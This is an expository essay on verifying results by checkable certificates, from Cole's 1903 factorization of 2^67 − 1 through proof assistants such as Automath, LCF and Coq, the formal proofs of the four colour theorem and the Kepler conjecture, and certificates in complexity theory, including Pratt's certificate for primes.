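# Checking certificates instead of trusting how an answer was found

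## Checking a result instead of trusting its source

Some answers come with a certificate, a record that lets a stranger confirm them with little effort. If someone claims to have factored a large number, the certificate can be the factors themselves, and if an AI model produces a claimed theorem, it can be a proof in a formal language. A short program then reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it. Certificates are attractive because a good check gives the same verdict no matter who or what supplied them. Since the 1960s mathematicians and computer scientists have built proof software, parts of complexity theory and methods for verifying programs around certificates, and by 2026 they were using the same methods on proofs written by AI models.

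An example from 1903 has all the parts in miniature. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of the exponents n up to 257 for which, he claimed, 2^n − 1 is prime. The list had five errors, as Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, recounts: 67 and 257 do not belong on it, and 61, 89 and 107 are missing. Nobody noticed any of them until 1883. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had by then concluded that 2^67 − 1 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers), which ProofWiki's *Factors of Mersenne Number M67* dates to 1876, but his method gave no factors. On October 31, 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented them to the American Mathematical Society:

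2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding the factors was hard. In *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, Cole (1903) started from a table of quadratic remainders, which are the remainders that perfect squares leave when divided by 2^67 − 1. Each one rules out about half of the possible factors. Cole used them to search the first sixteen million whole numbers, relying in part on a "presumption" about −23 that he did not prove, and found no factor. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which factors into (x − y)(x + y). The remainders narrowed the candidates for x much faster than they had narrowed the possible factors, and he found x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783. The paper never explains how he built the table. In *How Cole factored 2^67*, shreevatsa notes this omission and the great effort the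 table must have taken.

Checking the answer takes one long multiplication. The first factor has nine digits, so there are nine rows to add up. The other side of the equation comes from doubling 1 sixty-seven times and subtracting 1. Both calculations give the same 21 digits. They would still agree even if Cole's presumption about −23 had been false or half his table had been wrong. According to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, a computer now finds the factors in a few seconds, but they are no more correct than the ones Cole found.

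### The parts of a check

The generator is whatever produced the answer and its certificate, here Cole with his table. The certificate is the pair of factors. The checker is a procedure that takes a statement and a certificate and accepts or rejects. Here it takes a number N and a pair (a, b), and accepts exactly when a and b are both greater than 1 and a × b = N. The formal statement is the claim in the checker's terms: there exist whole numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is N.

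A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a false statement. The factor checker is sound because any pair it accepts consists of the factors whose existence the statement asserts. Soundness concerns only acceptances. Rejecting a pair shows that the pair is wrong, but N may still have other factors. A checker that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Soundness also doesn't guarantee that true statements have certificates short enough to check. The problems whose "yes" answers do have such certificates form the class NP.

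The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checker's acceptance to be reliable. When a person checks a multiplication at a blackboard, it includes the rules of long multiplication, the person's care in following them, and the copying of the digits. The trusted base for software is longer. In *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, Chihani, Miller and Renaud describe what one must trust when using their own proof checker. This includes the logical system it rests on, their coding of that system, the implementation of the programming language, with its parsers, compilers and garbage collectors, and the processor. One does not have to trust the program that found the proof, which is the reason for checking proofs this way, since such programs are large and change constantly. Chihani and colleagues think it neither easy nor desirable to verify these programs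 as a whole, and propose checking each output instead. Proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, do the same when they rely on a small kernel to accept or reject each proof.

In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) drew a related distinction between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it to a public, calling the first the "context of discovery" and the second the "context of justification". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the view that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone reached it became widely accepted in the nineteenth century. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that the labels have never had a single agreed meaning, but one version she discusses separates the question "How did someone come to accept that p?" from the question "Is p justified?" Certificates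 make the second question much narrower, because checking one takes only a procedure that anyone can carry out, rather than the competent reader needed to judge a published argument.

### Why the source drops out

A checker is sound if, for every statement S and every certificate c, S is true whenever the checker accepts c for S. The generator can affect the verdict only through the certificate it produces, and soundness covers every certificate, including those written by someone incompetent or dishonest. Cole could have guessed the factors, stolen them, or presented them believing they were wrong, and their product would have been the same.

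Chihani and colleagues designed their checker with such suppliers in mind. Outsiders may write small programs that steer the kernel through a proof, but the interface prevents any such program, however badly coded or "malicious", from adding a rule of inference. Chihani and colleagues also point out that acceptance establishes little about the certificate itself. If a supplier submits a supposed resolution refutation (a particular style of proof by contradiction) and the checker accepts it, one may conclude that the formula is a theorem, but not that the submission was a proper resolution refutation.

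A witness's word works differently, and a line of probability shows where. After a report, the odds that a claim is true are

P(true | report) / P(false | report) = P(true) / P(false) × P(report | true) / P(report | false)

The last fraction compares how often the reporter makes the report when the claim is true with how often they make it when the claim is false. Estimating it requires knowing something about the reporter's skill and honesty. If we replace "report" with "the checker accepts", soundness makes P(accept | false) zero for every generator. An accepted claim is therefore true regardless of the generator's reputation.

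Lucas was a brilliant mathematician, but he made mistakes. Cole mentions an announcement in which Lucas said his calculations indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite. He was right about the first, but the second is prime, as a railroad employee named R. E. Powers found in 1911 with an ordinary calculating machine. Both claims rested on Lucas's authority and neither came with factors, so a reader could not tell which was right without redoing the work.

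Lucas had the same trouble trusting his own result. To test 2^127 − 1, he represented binary digits by pawns on a board of 127 by 127 squares, which historians estimate took 170 to 300 hours. He did the calculation only once and, as Corry describes, had no permanent record of the many partial results, so he claimed only that he "thought" he had proved the number prime, which it is. Anyone can check Cole's factorization by multiplying the factors, but the only source for the story that the search took him "three years of Sundays" is the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, whose anecdotes historians tend to distrust.

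The strength of statistical evidence also depends on how it was obtained. In 1886 Paul Seelhoff, a German schoolteacher, published a criterion for primes and applied it to 20,408,568,497. He reasoned that each independent quadratic remainder halves the number of possible divisors, so his sixteen remainders would leave only one candidate in 65,536. Believing he had fewer than 1,600 primes to exclude, he declared the number prime. shreevatsa retraces the calculation and finds that Seelhoff made a mistake in eliminating common factors and also miscounted the primes to exclude, of which there were 13,252. The number is 9,719 × 2,099,863, which the reader can confirm in a minute or two. The figure of one in 65,536 was only as reliable as the steps behind it, and a reader could not tell from the figure alone whether those steps were right. Similarly, a striking result from one planned clinical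 trial deserves much more belief than the same figures picked out of twenty trials, even though the two look identical on the page.

In *Quadratic Residues in Factorization*, Hall (1933) called the usual way of identifying a prime by its remainders a "negative" proof, because an error in the calculation might lead to the same result, and he set out to find a positive one. A factorization is positive in this sense, because if an error in the search leads to a wrong pair of factors, multiplying them shows that their product is wrong.

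A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Cole thought Seelhoff's proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime was "hardly satisfactory", but he confirmed with his own computation that the number is prime.

### Where the source comes back

Let B be the set of faulty certificates that the checker accepts. The chance that a generator gets a false statement accepted is the chance that its output is in B. So far we have assumed that B is empty, which makes this chance zero for every generator. If B has even one member, the chance can be anything from nearly zero to certainty, depending on the generator.

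Suppose a checker tests Cole's factorization of 2^67 − 1 only by comparing remainders on division by 9 (casting out nines). Both of Cole's factors leave remainder 1, and so does 2^67 − 1, so the correct pair passes. The check catches any single misread digit, unless a copyist confuses a 0 with a 9. But it always misses swapped digits, such as 278 for 287 at the end of the second factor, because the remainder depends only on the sum of the digits. The risk of accepting a wrong answer therefore depends on which errors the generator tends to make, even when everybody is honest. A forger can pass the check even more easily, by adding 9 to either factor.

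As a test's exceptions become rarer, someone who knows them gains a larger advantage over chance. A well-known test for primes checks whether 2^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N, as a theorem of Fermat's guarantees for every odd prime N. Lucas knew that some composite numbers also pass, among them 2,701 = 37 × 73. Other tests have far fewer exceptions. *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW Primality Test*, by Baillie, Fiori and Wagstaff, describes one, related to Lucas's methods, that only five composite numbers below 10^15 pass. Someone who picks odd composite numbers in that range at random will hit one of the five about once in 90 trillion attempts, while someone who has the list can pick one on the first attempt. Used alone, the test is therefore reliable in practice against accidental errors but gives no protection against an opponent. The paper adds it to a combination of two other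 tests. No one has reported an odd composite number that passes even those two together when the parameters are chosen properly, which is reassuring but weaker than a proof that none exists.

A program can find an exception without being told to cheat. A random wrong value for Cole's second factor passes the remainder check about one time in nine. If a program submits random values until the checker accepts one, it has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding within twenty attempts. Any generator that makes many attempts and keeps what passes searches B in this way. This matters in practice because working proof checkers have had faults of this kind.

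### Four conditions

The source of a result is irrelevant to its truth, and the result is enough for the purpose at hand, when four conditions hold:

1. The checker is sound.
2. The formal statement is the intended one.
3. Someone actually ran the check on that statement.
4. The truth of that statement is all one needs.

The checker for Cole's number is easy to trust because long multiplication is very well understood. The wording of the statement it checks needs more care. Without the requirement that both factors exceed 1, the checker would accept 1 × N for any N, and so would label every prime composite even with correct arithmetic. Cole also set out to find prime factors, and the multiplication shows only that his two numbers have the right product, not that either is prime. A reader who wants the complete factorization needs two more certificates, one for the primality of each factor.

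A reader who hears that an audience in New York watched the two calculations agree has only Bell's word for it. "It has been checked" is testimony until one runs the check oneself or has good reason to trust whoever did. The check also has to be of the right number. Some have explained the absence of 61 from Mersenne's list as a printer's error, but a correct calculation about 2^61 − 1 proves nothing about 2^67 − 1.

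A correct result is enough for some uses but not for others. Someone who wants to factor the next number learns almost nothing from the two factors and has to study Cole's method, so the unproved presumption and the missing account of the table matter to them. A correct result may also not be secret, which is a problem for RSA encryption because it relies on a number whose two prime factors only its owner knows. An owner who buys such a pair from a supplier can check the product, and can use further certificates to check that both factors are prime, but these checks can't show whether the supplier kept a copy.

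## Proof assistants with a small trusted core, 1967–2017

One long multiplication confirms Cole's factors, but most theorems have no certificate that short. A mathematician can offer a proof instead, but ordinary proofs leave many steps to the reader. A simple program can check a proof only if the author writes out every step in a fixed formal language. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began designing such a language, Automath, in Eindhoven in 1967. Eindhoven University of Technology's *About Automath* describes the project that followed, roughly from 1970 to 1975, as the first big enterprise for the automated verification of mathematics.

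De Bruijn wanted the computer to check proofs, a more modest goal than finding them. He recalls in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* that Leibniz and Boole, long before computers, had already played with replacing thought by a kind of algebra but lacked the means to carry it far. In *The design of Automath*, he describes the principle of his own language as "whatever is said correctly, is correct". A text that obeys the rules of the language is valid mathematics, given its axioms, and needs no further test.

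### Proofs as terms

Automath achieves this with types. Each expression in a typed programming language has a type, such as "number" or "list of words", and the compiler rejects a program that tries to divide a number by a word. De Bruijn treated each proposition as a type and its proofs as the members of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that P(x) holds for every x in S is a function that takes any x in S and returns a proof of P(x). The notation t : P, which normally means "t has type P", also means "t is a proof of P". To check a proof, a program works out the type of t and compares it with P. Logicians call this idea "propositions as types", or the Curry–Howard correspondence, after Haskell Curry and William Howard, who noticed it independently of de Bruijn.

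The proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is small enough to follow completely. Write ∧ for "and", → for "implies", and λx : P. t for the function that takes an x of type P and returns t. The proof needs four rules:

- If a : A and b : B, then pair(a, b) : A ∧ B.
- If p : A ∧ B, then first(p) : A.
- If p : A ∧ B, then second(p) : B.
- If t : Q under the assumption x : P, then (λx : P. t) : P → Q.

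The whole proof is this term:

λp : A ∧ B. pair(second(p), first(p))

It is a function that takes a proof of A ∧ B, pulls out its two halves and pairs them in the opposite order. An Automath author would give each intermediate result a name and a line of its own. In simplified modern notation, and with A and B already declared as propositions, the lines and the kernel's work on them look like this:

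| Line | Type | What the kernel verifies |
|---|---|---|
| assume p | A ∧ B | A ∧ B is a well-formed proposition, so one may assume a proof of it |
| d1 := second(p) | B | p has a type of the form "X and Y", and here Y is B |
| d2 := first(p) | A | p has a type of the form "X and Y", and here X is A |
| d3 := pair(d1, d2) | B ∧ A | d1 has type B and d2 has type A, in that order |
| d4 := λp : A ∧ B. d3 | A ∧ B → B ∧ A | d3 has type B ∧ A under the assumption p, which the function rule now removes |

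Finally, the kernel compares the last type with the formal statement, finds that they match, and accepts the proof. If the author had written pair(first(p), second(p)) instead, the term would be valid but would prove A ∧ B → A ∧ B, so the final comparison would fail. The term second(second(p)) would fail earlier, because second(p) has type B, which is not known to be a conjunction. The term's author has already found the proof, and the form of each term determines which rule applies, so the kernel never has to search.

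*Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) explains that an Automath text, which de Bruijn called a book, contains only three kinds of line. An assumption line introduces a variable, as in the first row of the table. A definition line names a term, and since proofs are terms, every theorem is a definition. A primitive line introduces something, such as the number 0 or an axiom, without defining or proving it. The program checks each new line against the lines before it. The language has no built-in logic, so the writer of a book must supply one. For example, the rules for pair, first and second could be added as primitive lines. A reader can therefore find out what a proof takes for granted by looking up the primitive lines.

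In the main test of the system, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which builds the number systems from simple axioms. Geuvers and Nederpelt report that his translation has 13,433 lines, of which only 26 are primitive. A program by the computer scientist I. Zandleven checked the translation.

Comparing two types is sometimes harder than in the example. Suppose u proves that A is a subset of B, and the next step applies u to an element x. The checker must first unfold "A is a subset of B" into its definition, "every x in A is also in B". Checking Landau's book took more than 20,000 of these unfoldings and over 6,000 steps that evaluated a function applied to an argument. Geuvers and Nederpelt report that the program sometimes had considerable trouble because it could unfold expressions in so many ways. De Bruijn was happy to help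 by adding a definition or an auxiliary lemma. The program had to verify the lemma's proof too, so this did not weaken the check.

### Theorems without stored proofs

Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, a problem the British computer scientist Robin Milner ran into in 1972 with his proof assistant Stanford LCF. Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that dozens of researchers shared the laboratory's computer, which could address little more than one megabyte. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away their proofs. Paulson quotes Milner's colleague Mike Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

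A system that discards proofs must have some other way to stop people from declaring anything they like to be a theorem. Milner used an abstract data type, which is a type whose values other code can create only through a fixed set of functions. In LCF the type is "theorem", and the functions are the axioms and the inference rules. The example then becomes a short program. On each line the left side shows the call and the right side shows the theorem that it returns, with ⊢ separating the assumptions from the conclusion:

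```
h = assume(A ∧ B)          A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B
r = right(h)               A ∧ B ⊢ B
l = left(h)                A ∧ B ⊢ A
c = conj(r, l)             A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A
t = discharge(A ∧ B, c)    ⊢ A ∧ B → B ∧ A
```

Each function checks its inputs before returning anything. For example, `right` fails unless its input is a theorem whose conclusion is a conjunction. Once the program has finished, the system needs to keep only the statement of `t` and can discard the rest. A user who tries to construct the theorem "⊢ false" directly gets a type error from the programming language. The trusted base therefore includes both the functions that implement the rules and the compiler that enforces the restriction.

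An outsider can recheck less with LCF than with Automath or a later type-theory system such as Coq (now Rocq). With those systems, a sceptic can obtain the proof term and write a program to check it, on any computer and in any language. The sceptic then has to trust only that program and the logic. Vestergaard (2003) concluded in *Certainty of formal proofs* that bugs in the original prover, however many, do not affect the certainty of the result. LCF produces no record of the proof to check. A sceptic can rerun the author's script, but on the same kernel, so a kernel error that let a false theorem through would do so again.

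In both kinds of system, the script is separate from the proof. The script is what a person types, often brief instructions to try a particular method, and the proof is the basic steps that result. Neither kind of kernel examines the script.

### Naming the criterion

De Bruijn's requirement got its name in 1997, thirty years after he started. In *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science*, the logician Henk Barendregt proposed that a complicated system, which may contain software errors, should make its proof objects public in a form that "a reasonably simple proof-checker can verify". The checker itself should be simple enough for a person to verify by hand. He called this the de Bruijn criterion, in a passage that pqnelson reproduces in *On Kernel Size*. Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (2005) defines the criterion as "the possibility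 of independent checking by a small program". The proof may run to several megabytes, but the program only has to confirm that each step follows one of a small number of rules.

People also use the name more loosely. Wiedijk, in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, applies it to any system in which only a small part of the program has to be right for the whole to be sound. LCF systems qualify under this definition, though they deliver no certificate. His research proposal, now many years old, gives approximate kernel sizes of 700 lines for HOL Light, 5,000 for Isabelle, 6,000 for HOL4, 7,000 for ProofPower and 14,000 for Coq. He also cites a rate of about two bugs per thousand lines for production software. At that rate, HOL Light's kernel would have one or two bugs and Coq's would have about 28. The comparison is crude, because experts examine kernels much more closely than ordinary software,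 but it shows why people care about kernel size.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), Robert Pollack imagined someone announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked how anyone else could use it as evidence. He separated the question of whether the supposed proof is a derivation in the formal system from the question of whether the statement it derives is Fermat's Last Theorem. Independent checking can settle the first question, but however short the kernel is, someone has to settle the second by reading the statement and all the definitions it depends on. A flawless proof is no use if one of those definitions is wrong, as users of AI-written proofs found again in the 2020s.

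A checker saves a sceptic effort only if it is much shorter than what it checks, or if many proofs share it. Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* reports in a footnote that J Moore, one of the creators of the prover NQTHM, once remarked that for years it would have been easier to read all the proofs NQTHM had checked than to read its code. According to the footnote, the code was longer than all the proofs together until Natarajan Shankar used the system for Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

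One can also prove the checker correct, and Wiedijk describes two attempts. In the late 1990s Bruno Barras formalized the theory behind Coq inside Coq and extracted a working checker of a few hundred lines. Hardly anyone used it, because Coq's real kernel had grown much larger and more sophisticated. In 2006 John Harrison started instead from the actual code of HOL Light's kernel. He removed some features to make the task manageable, and the version he verified could no longer check existing HOL proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Harrison therefore added a strong axiom that implies the logic is consistent, and used it to prove that the program never accepts a proof of a false statement. Users then have to trust a few lines of assumption instead of hundreds of lines of code.

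LCF systems can also produce certificates if someone extends them to record their proof steps. Isabelle follows Milner's design, but Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, have it export proof terms to a separate checker that they proved correct. They preferred this to verifying Isabelle's own kernel. Its developers had optimized it for speed with features such as multithreading, which had caused a soundness problem in the past. The new checker is slow and at the time could handle only theories of moderate size. For those theories, though, a reader no longer has to trust the kernel.

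### Search outside the kernel, computation inside it

Writing the term for A ∧ B → B ∧ A by hand is easy, but writing one for a research paper would be extremely tedious. People write tactics instead, which are programs that carry out routine parts of a proof, such as simplifying an equation or splitting a claim into cases. Coq users rarely see the terms their tactics build. Paulson mentions that an Isabelle user may have six other proof engines searching for a proof at the same time.

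None of these programs belongs to the trusted base. A tactic in an LCF system can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions, and a tactic in Coq has to build a term that the kernel then checks. If a bug makes a tactic swap the two halves of a conjunction, the tactic fails or proves a different theorem, which is inconvenient but does not mislead the user. Developers can therefore add clever, badly tested automation without enlarging the trusted base. Chihani and colleagues rely on the same separation between untrusted proof construction and trusted checking.

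Heavy calculation is difficult for a proof assistant with a small trusted core. To prove Cole's equation for 2^67 − 1, HOL Light works digit by digit from basic rules, which creates many small intermediate theorems. Coq's kernel can instead evaluate both sides and check that they are the same number, so the proof term only has to prove that a number equals itself. The same method works for much larger tasks. In a technique called reflection, users write a program that tests some property, prove once that the program is correct, and then have the kernel run it on thousands of cases.

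Letting the checker do calculations makes proofs much shorter, but they no longer contain the steps. An independent checker has to repeat the calculation, and if it evaluates programs slowly it may never finish. A faster evaluator needs more code, all of which has to be trusted. This choice explains part of the gap between HOL Light's 700 lines of trusted code and Coq's 14,000, although Coq's richer logic also needs more code. Recording every step instead makes the files enormous. Färber (2021) notes in *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* that exported proofs can run to gigabytes and take considerable time to check.

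Färber's work concerns a compromise between the two. Dedukti, a checker for proofs from many different systems, lets users add rewrite rules, which make the kernel treat one expression as equal to another. A few well-chosen rules can save many steps. But each rule is also an assumption, and someone has to establish separately that the rules always terminate and don't lead to conflicting results. Färber reimplemented a small part of Dedukti so that it could check several proofs at once. His version was faster than the original on all five of his test collections, which suggests that a small checker can also be fast if it is designed for speed.

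### What formalization costs

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal text divided by the length of the ordinary text it translates. With a factor of 4, a ten-page proof becomes forty pages of formal text. Paulson (2021), in *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH*, reports de Bruijn's observation that the ratio stayed constant as the mathematics became more advanced. This was encouraging because a factor that grew with difficulty would have made modern research impractical to formalize. However, Landau wrote with unusual care and detail, and Paulson regrets that few other authors do. A terser original gives a larger factor even if the formal proof is the same length.

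The factor also measures only length, and the main burden is labour. In 2008 the American mathematician Thomas Hales put the standard benchmark at one week of work per printed page of textbook mathematics. The proofs of two famous theorems, which human readers had failed to settle, tested whether anyone would do that much work.

### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a flaw in it.

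In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. They assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They argued that this map must contain at least one of more than a thousand listed arrangements of regions, and a computer then showed, over more than a thousand hours, that it could not contain any of them. No one could check the computer's part by hand, and the rest was hardly easier to check because it consisted of hundreds of pages of case analysis. Ulrich Schmidt worked through about 40 percent of this analysis for a thesis in 1981 and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the same kind with 633 arrangements, but readers still had to trust the programs.

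Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a formal version of this simpler proof in Coq in 2005, after several years of work that he had begun with Benjamin Werner. It was about 60,000 lines long. He handled the computer's part by reflection, which meant writing the programs in Coq's own language, proving them correct, and having the kernel run them. Wiedijk notes that Gonthier experimented with each program and began proving it correct only once it seemed reasonable.

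The formalization changed what one has to trust to accept the proof, without overturning any of the argument by Robertson and colleagues. Before 2005, this included a long case analysis and several special-purpose programs that few people had studied. Afterwards, it consisted of Coq's kernel, which many other projects relied on, and a short set of definitions of maps and colourings. The work also produced some new mathematics, because Gonthier replaced arguments that depended on pictures of the plane with a purely combinatorial description of maps. However, the proof requires the kernel to do a lot of computation, so a sceptic would find it hard to repeat with a tiny checker that evaluates programs slowly.

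### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had roughly 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof. After about four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify the proof. The journal published the paper in 2005. The referees were experts and had found no fatal error, but the 99 percent figure was a measure of their own confidence.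 Another mathematician could do little with it except trust them or start checking the proof again.

Hales had already launched the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof. At a week per page, 300 pages would have taken one person about six years, but he estimated twenty because the calculations also needed formal proofs. The team finished in August 2014 and published a 22-author paper on the work in 2017.

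Färber notes that the verification used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. HOL Light handled the main text and nearly a thousand inequalities that had to hold over whole ranges of values. The inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. For another large set of bounds, ordinary optimization software found the answers and supplied numbers that HOL Light could use to confirm them, so the team did not have to trust the optimizer. Isabelle handled a list of graphs that describe every possible counterexample.

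Flyspeck found mistakes in the 1998 proof. In 2010 Hales and colleagues published a revision with a list of errata, and the formal proof follows a reorganized argument that Hales wrote with formalization in mind. The formal proof therefore establishes that the conjecture is true, but not that every page of the 1998 proof was right. Gertrud Bauer, Tobias Nipkow and Paula Schultz checked Hales's original list of 5,128 graphs in 2006 and found that it was complete and that 2,771 of the graphs were enough.

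The word "verified" can also obscure the fact that no single kernel checked the entire proof at once. The final theorem in HOL Light is that the conjecture follows from two assumptions, the inequalities and the classification of graphs. The team proved the inequalities in many separate runs of HOL Light and the classification in Isabelle. Someone who wants to check the whole chain must therefore confirm that the statement about graphs means the same thing in both systems and that each run finished. A kernel does neither of these checks, but both are much easier than refereeing the original paper.

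### Proofs that nobody reads

Long before either project was complete, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued that formal proofs would never earn this kind of belief. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they described how mathematicians come to accept a theorem. Its author explains it to colleagues and circulates a draft, then referees read it. If it is interesting, other people find simpler proofs, generalize it and use it in their own work. Errors can surface at each stage, and a newly published proof has been through only the first few. They argued that formal proofs lack what makes ordinary proofs believable, because nobody does this for a proof that is long, tedious and usually of interest for only one purpose.

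Their main target was software verification. They also complained that specifications can be as complicated as the programs they describe, and that programs change all the time. But the argument about readers applies equally to mathematics. They pointed out that for almost all theorems, no one has ever carried out the formal deduction that is supposed to underlie the proof, yet mathematics works very well.

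The critics were right that few people would read these proofs. Few have read Gonthier's 60,000 lines, and nobody is likely to read every step that HOL Light took for the Kepler conjecture. But people don't have to read a proof to find its errors, because a sound checker can find them. Similarly, anyone can confirm Cole's factors by multiplying them, whether or not people find them interesting.

The social process also has a poor record on this sort of proof. Readers missed Kempe's mistake for eleven years, and twelve referees gave up checking Hales's proof. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who keeps a list of errors in published proofs, asks people who call such errors rare what their evidence is, and whether the rate might be 20 or 40 percent. He does not claim to know the rate, but he argues that most errors may never be found, so the small number known is weak evidence that errors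 are rare.

Pollack accepts that belief in a proof depends on people and looks for where they are needed. He aims to reduce belief in a formal proof to the same psychological and philosophical issues as belief in a proof from a journal. People can read, discuss and reuse the rules of the logic and the code of a small checker, just as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said they do with good theorems. They can do the same with the final statement and its definitions. The social process still takes place, but on texts that are short compared with the proof, so people can finish reading them. One checker also serves thousands of theorems, so readers don't have to repeat the work of examining it for each one.

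Paulson also prefers to keep the proof readable. Sceptical mathematicians will want some assurance that doesn't depend on a computer, and they will see an independent checker as just more code. He therefore recommends scripts that display their intermediate claims, as those in Isabelle can. A reader may then notice a wrong definition, because the proof won't proceed as expected. Readable scripts help less when most of the work is calculation. In a mailing-list discussion between Makarius, Paulson and colleagues (2016), Mark Adams pointed out that much of Flyspeck consists of highly automated steps, especially for inequalities, and that a readable script does little to explain them.

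De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also thought that people get more from a proof than the knowledge that a theorem is true, and a kernel can't supply anything beyond that knowledge. Anyone who wants to understand why the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest will read Hales's written account of the argument rather than the proof objects.

Pollack himself had a different reservation. He argues that a machine check is a physical event, so relying on it requires empirical knowledge about chips and memory that informal mathematics does not need. One could reply that human readers rely on brains, which are also physical and fail more often than processors. A second check with different software on a different machine makes a shared fault much less likely but cannot rule one out.

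## Certificates in computation, from NP to interactive proofs, 1971–2011

Cole's certificate fits on one line, but the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took thousands of hours to check. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. In the early 1970s, researchers in the field began to ask which kinds of claim always have a short certificate that can be checked quickly, whatever language it is written in.

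### NP and co-NP

Every map can be coloured with at most four colours, and some need only three. Suppose someone claims that three colours are enough for a certain map of 100 regions. A colouring is a certificate for this claim, and a checker only has to confirm that regions sharing a border have different colours. If the claim is that three colours are not enough, the obvious check is to go through all 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) colourings.

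A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has a certificate that is short and quick to check, as a colouring is. More exactly, there must be a checker V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x of length n,

x is a yes-instance ⟺ V(x, w) accepts for some w of length at most p(n),

and the running time of V must also be at most a polynomial in n. Read from right to left, the condition is soundness: no certificate makes V accept a no-instance. Read from left to right, it is completeness: every yes-instance has a short certificate. The definition puts no limit on how long it takes to find w.

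The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers all have short certificates. Some maps have an obvious reason for needing a fourth colour. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so they need four. Nevada's five neighbours form a ring, and a ring of odd length needs three colours, so Nevada needs a fourth. Either pattern certifies that a map containing it needs a fourth colour. But three-colouring is in co-NP only if every map that needs a fourth colour has a short certificate, and nobody has found a kind of certificate that covers them all. Minea (2019) notes in his lecture slides that problems in NP have an easy check for "yes" and often none for "no".

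In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a fast method for deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete, and three-colouring maps is another example. Most researchers believe that NP-complete problems have no fast methods. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

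A stronger conjecture is that NP ≠ co-NP. It implies P ≠ NP, because a fast method for answering a question also answers the opposite question. It also implies that no NP-complete problem is in co-NP. If it holds, then for any sound and fast checker, and any polynomial limit on length, some maps that need four colours have no certificate within the limit, so no generator could produce one. Many other such maps could still have short certificates, and the rest could have long ones, like the enormous records that solvers now write when they find that a formula has no solution.

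### A certificate that 31 is prime

To claim that 31 is prime is also to claim that no pair of smaller factors exists. Vaughan Pratt of MIT nevertheless found a short certificate for every prime. His paper *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (1975) begins with Cole's lecture and compares someone who generates a certificate to a salesman who works overtime on a short sales pitch, which is worthwhile if there are many customers.

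The certificate for 31 consists of the number 3, called the base, and the prime factors 2, 3 and 5 of 30, which is 31 − 1. The checker confirms that 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 and then calculates four powers of 3, keeping only the remainder on division by 31:

| Power | Calculation | Remainder | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3^6 | 729 = 23 × 31 + 16 | 16 | not 1 |
| 3^10 | 3^5 leaves 26, and 26² = 676 | 25 | not 1 |
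| 3^15 | 25 × 26 = 650 | 30 | not 1 |
| 3^30 | 30² = 900 | 1 | 1 |

The exponents 15, 10 and 6 are 30 divided by 2, 3 and 5. These four results prove that 31 is prime. Let d be the smallest positive exponent for which 3^d leaves remainder 1 when divided by 31. The exponents that give remainder 1 are exactly the multiples of d, so d divides 30. If d were smaller than 30, then 30/d would be a multiple of 2, 3 or 5, so d would divide 15, 10 or 6, and 3^15, 3^10 or 3^6 would leave remainder 1. None does, so d = 30, and the powers 3^1 to 3^30 leave thirty different remainders. None of these remainders shares a factor greater than 1 with 31, because multiplying it by a further power of 3 gives remainder 1. The thirty remainders must be all the numbers from 1 to 30, so 31 is prime.

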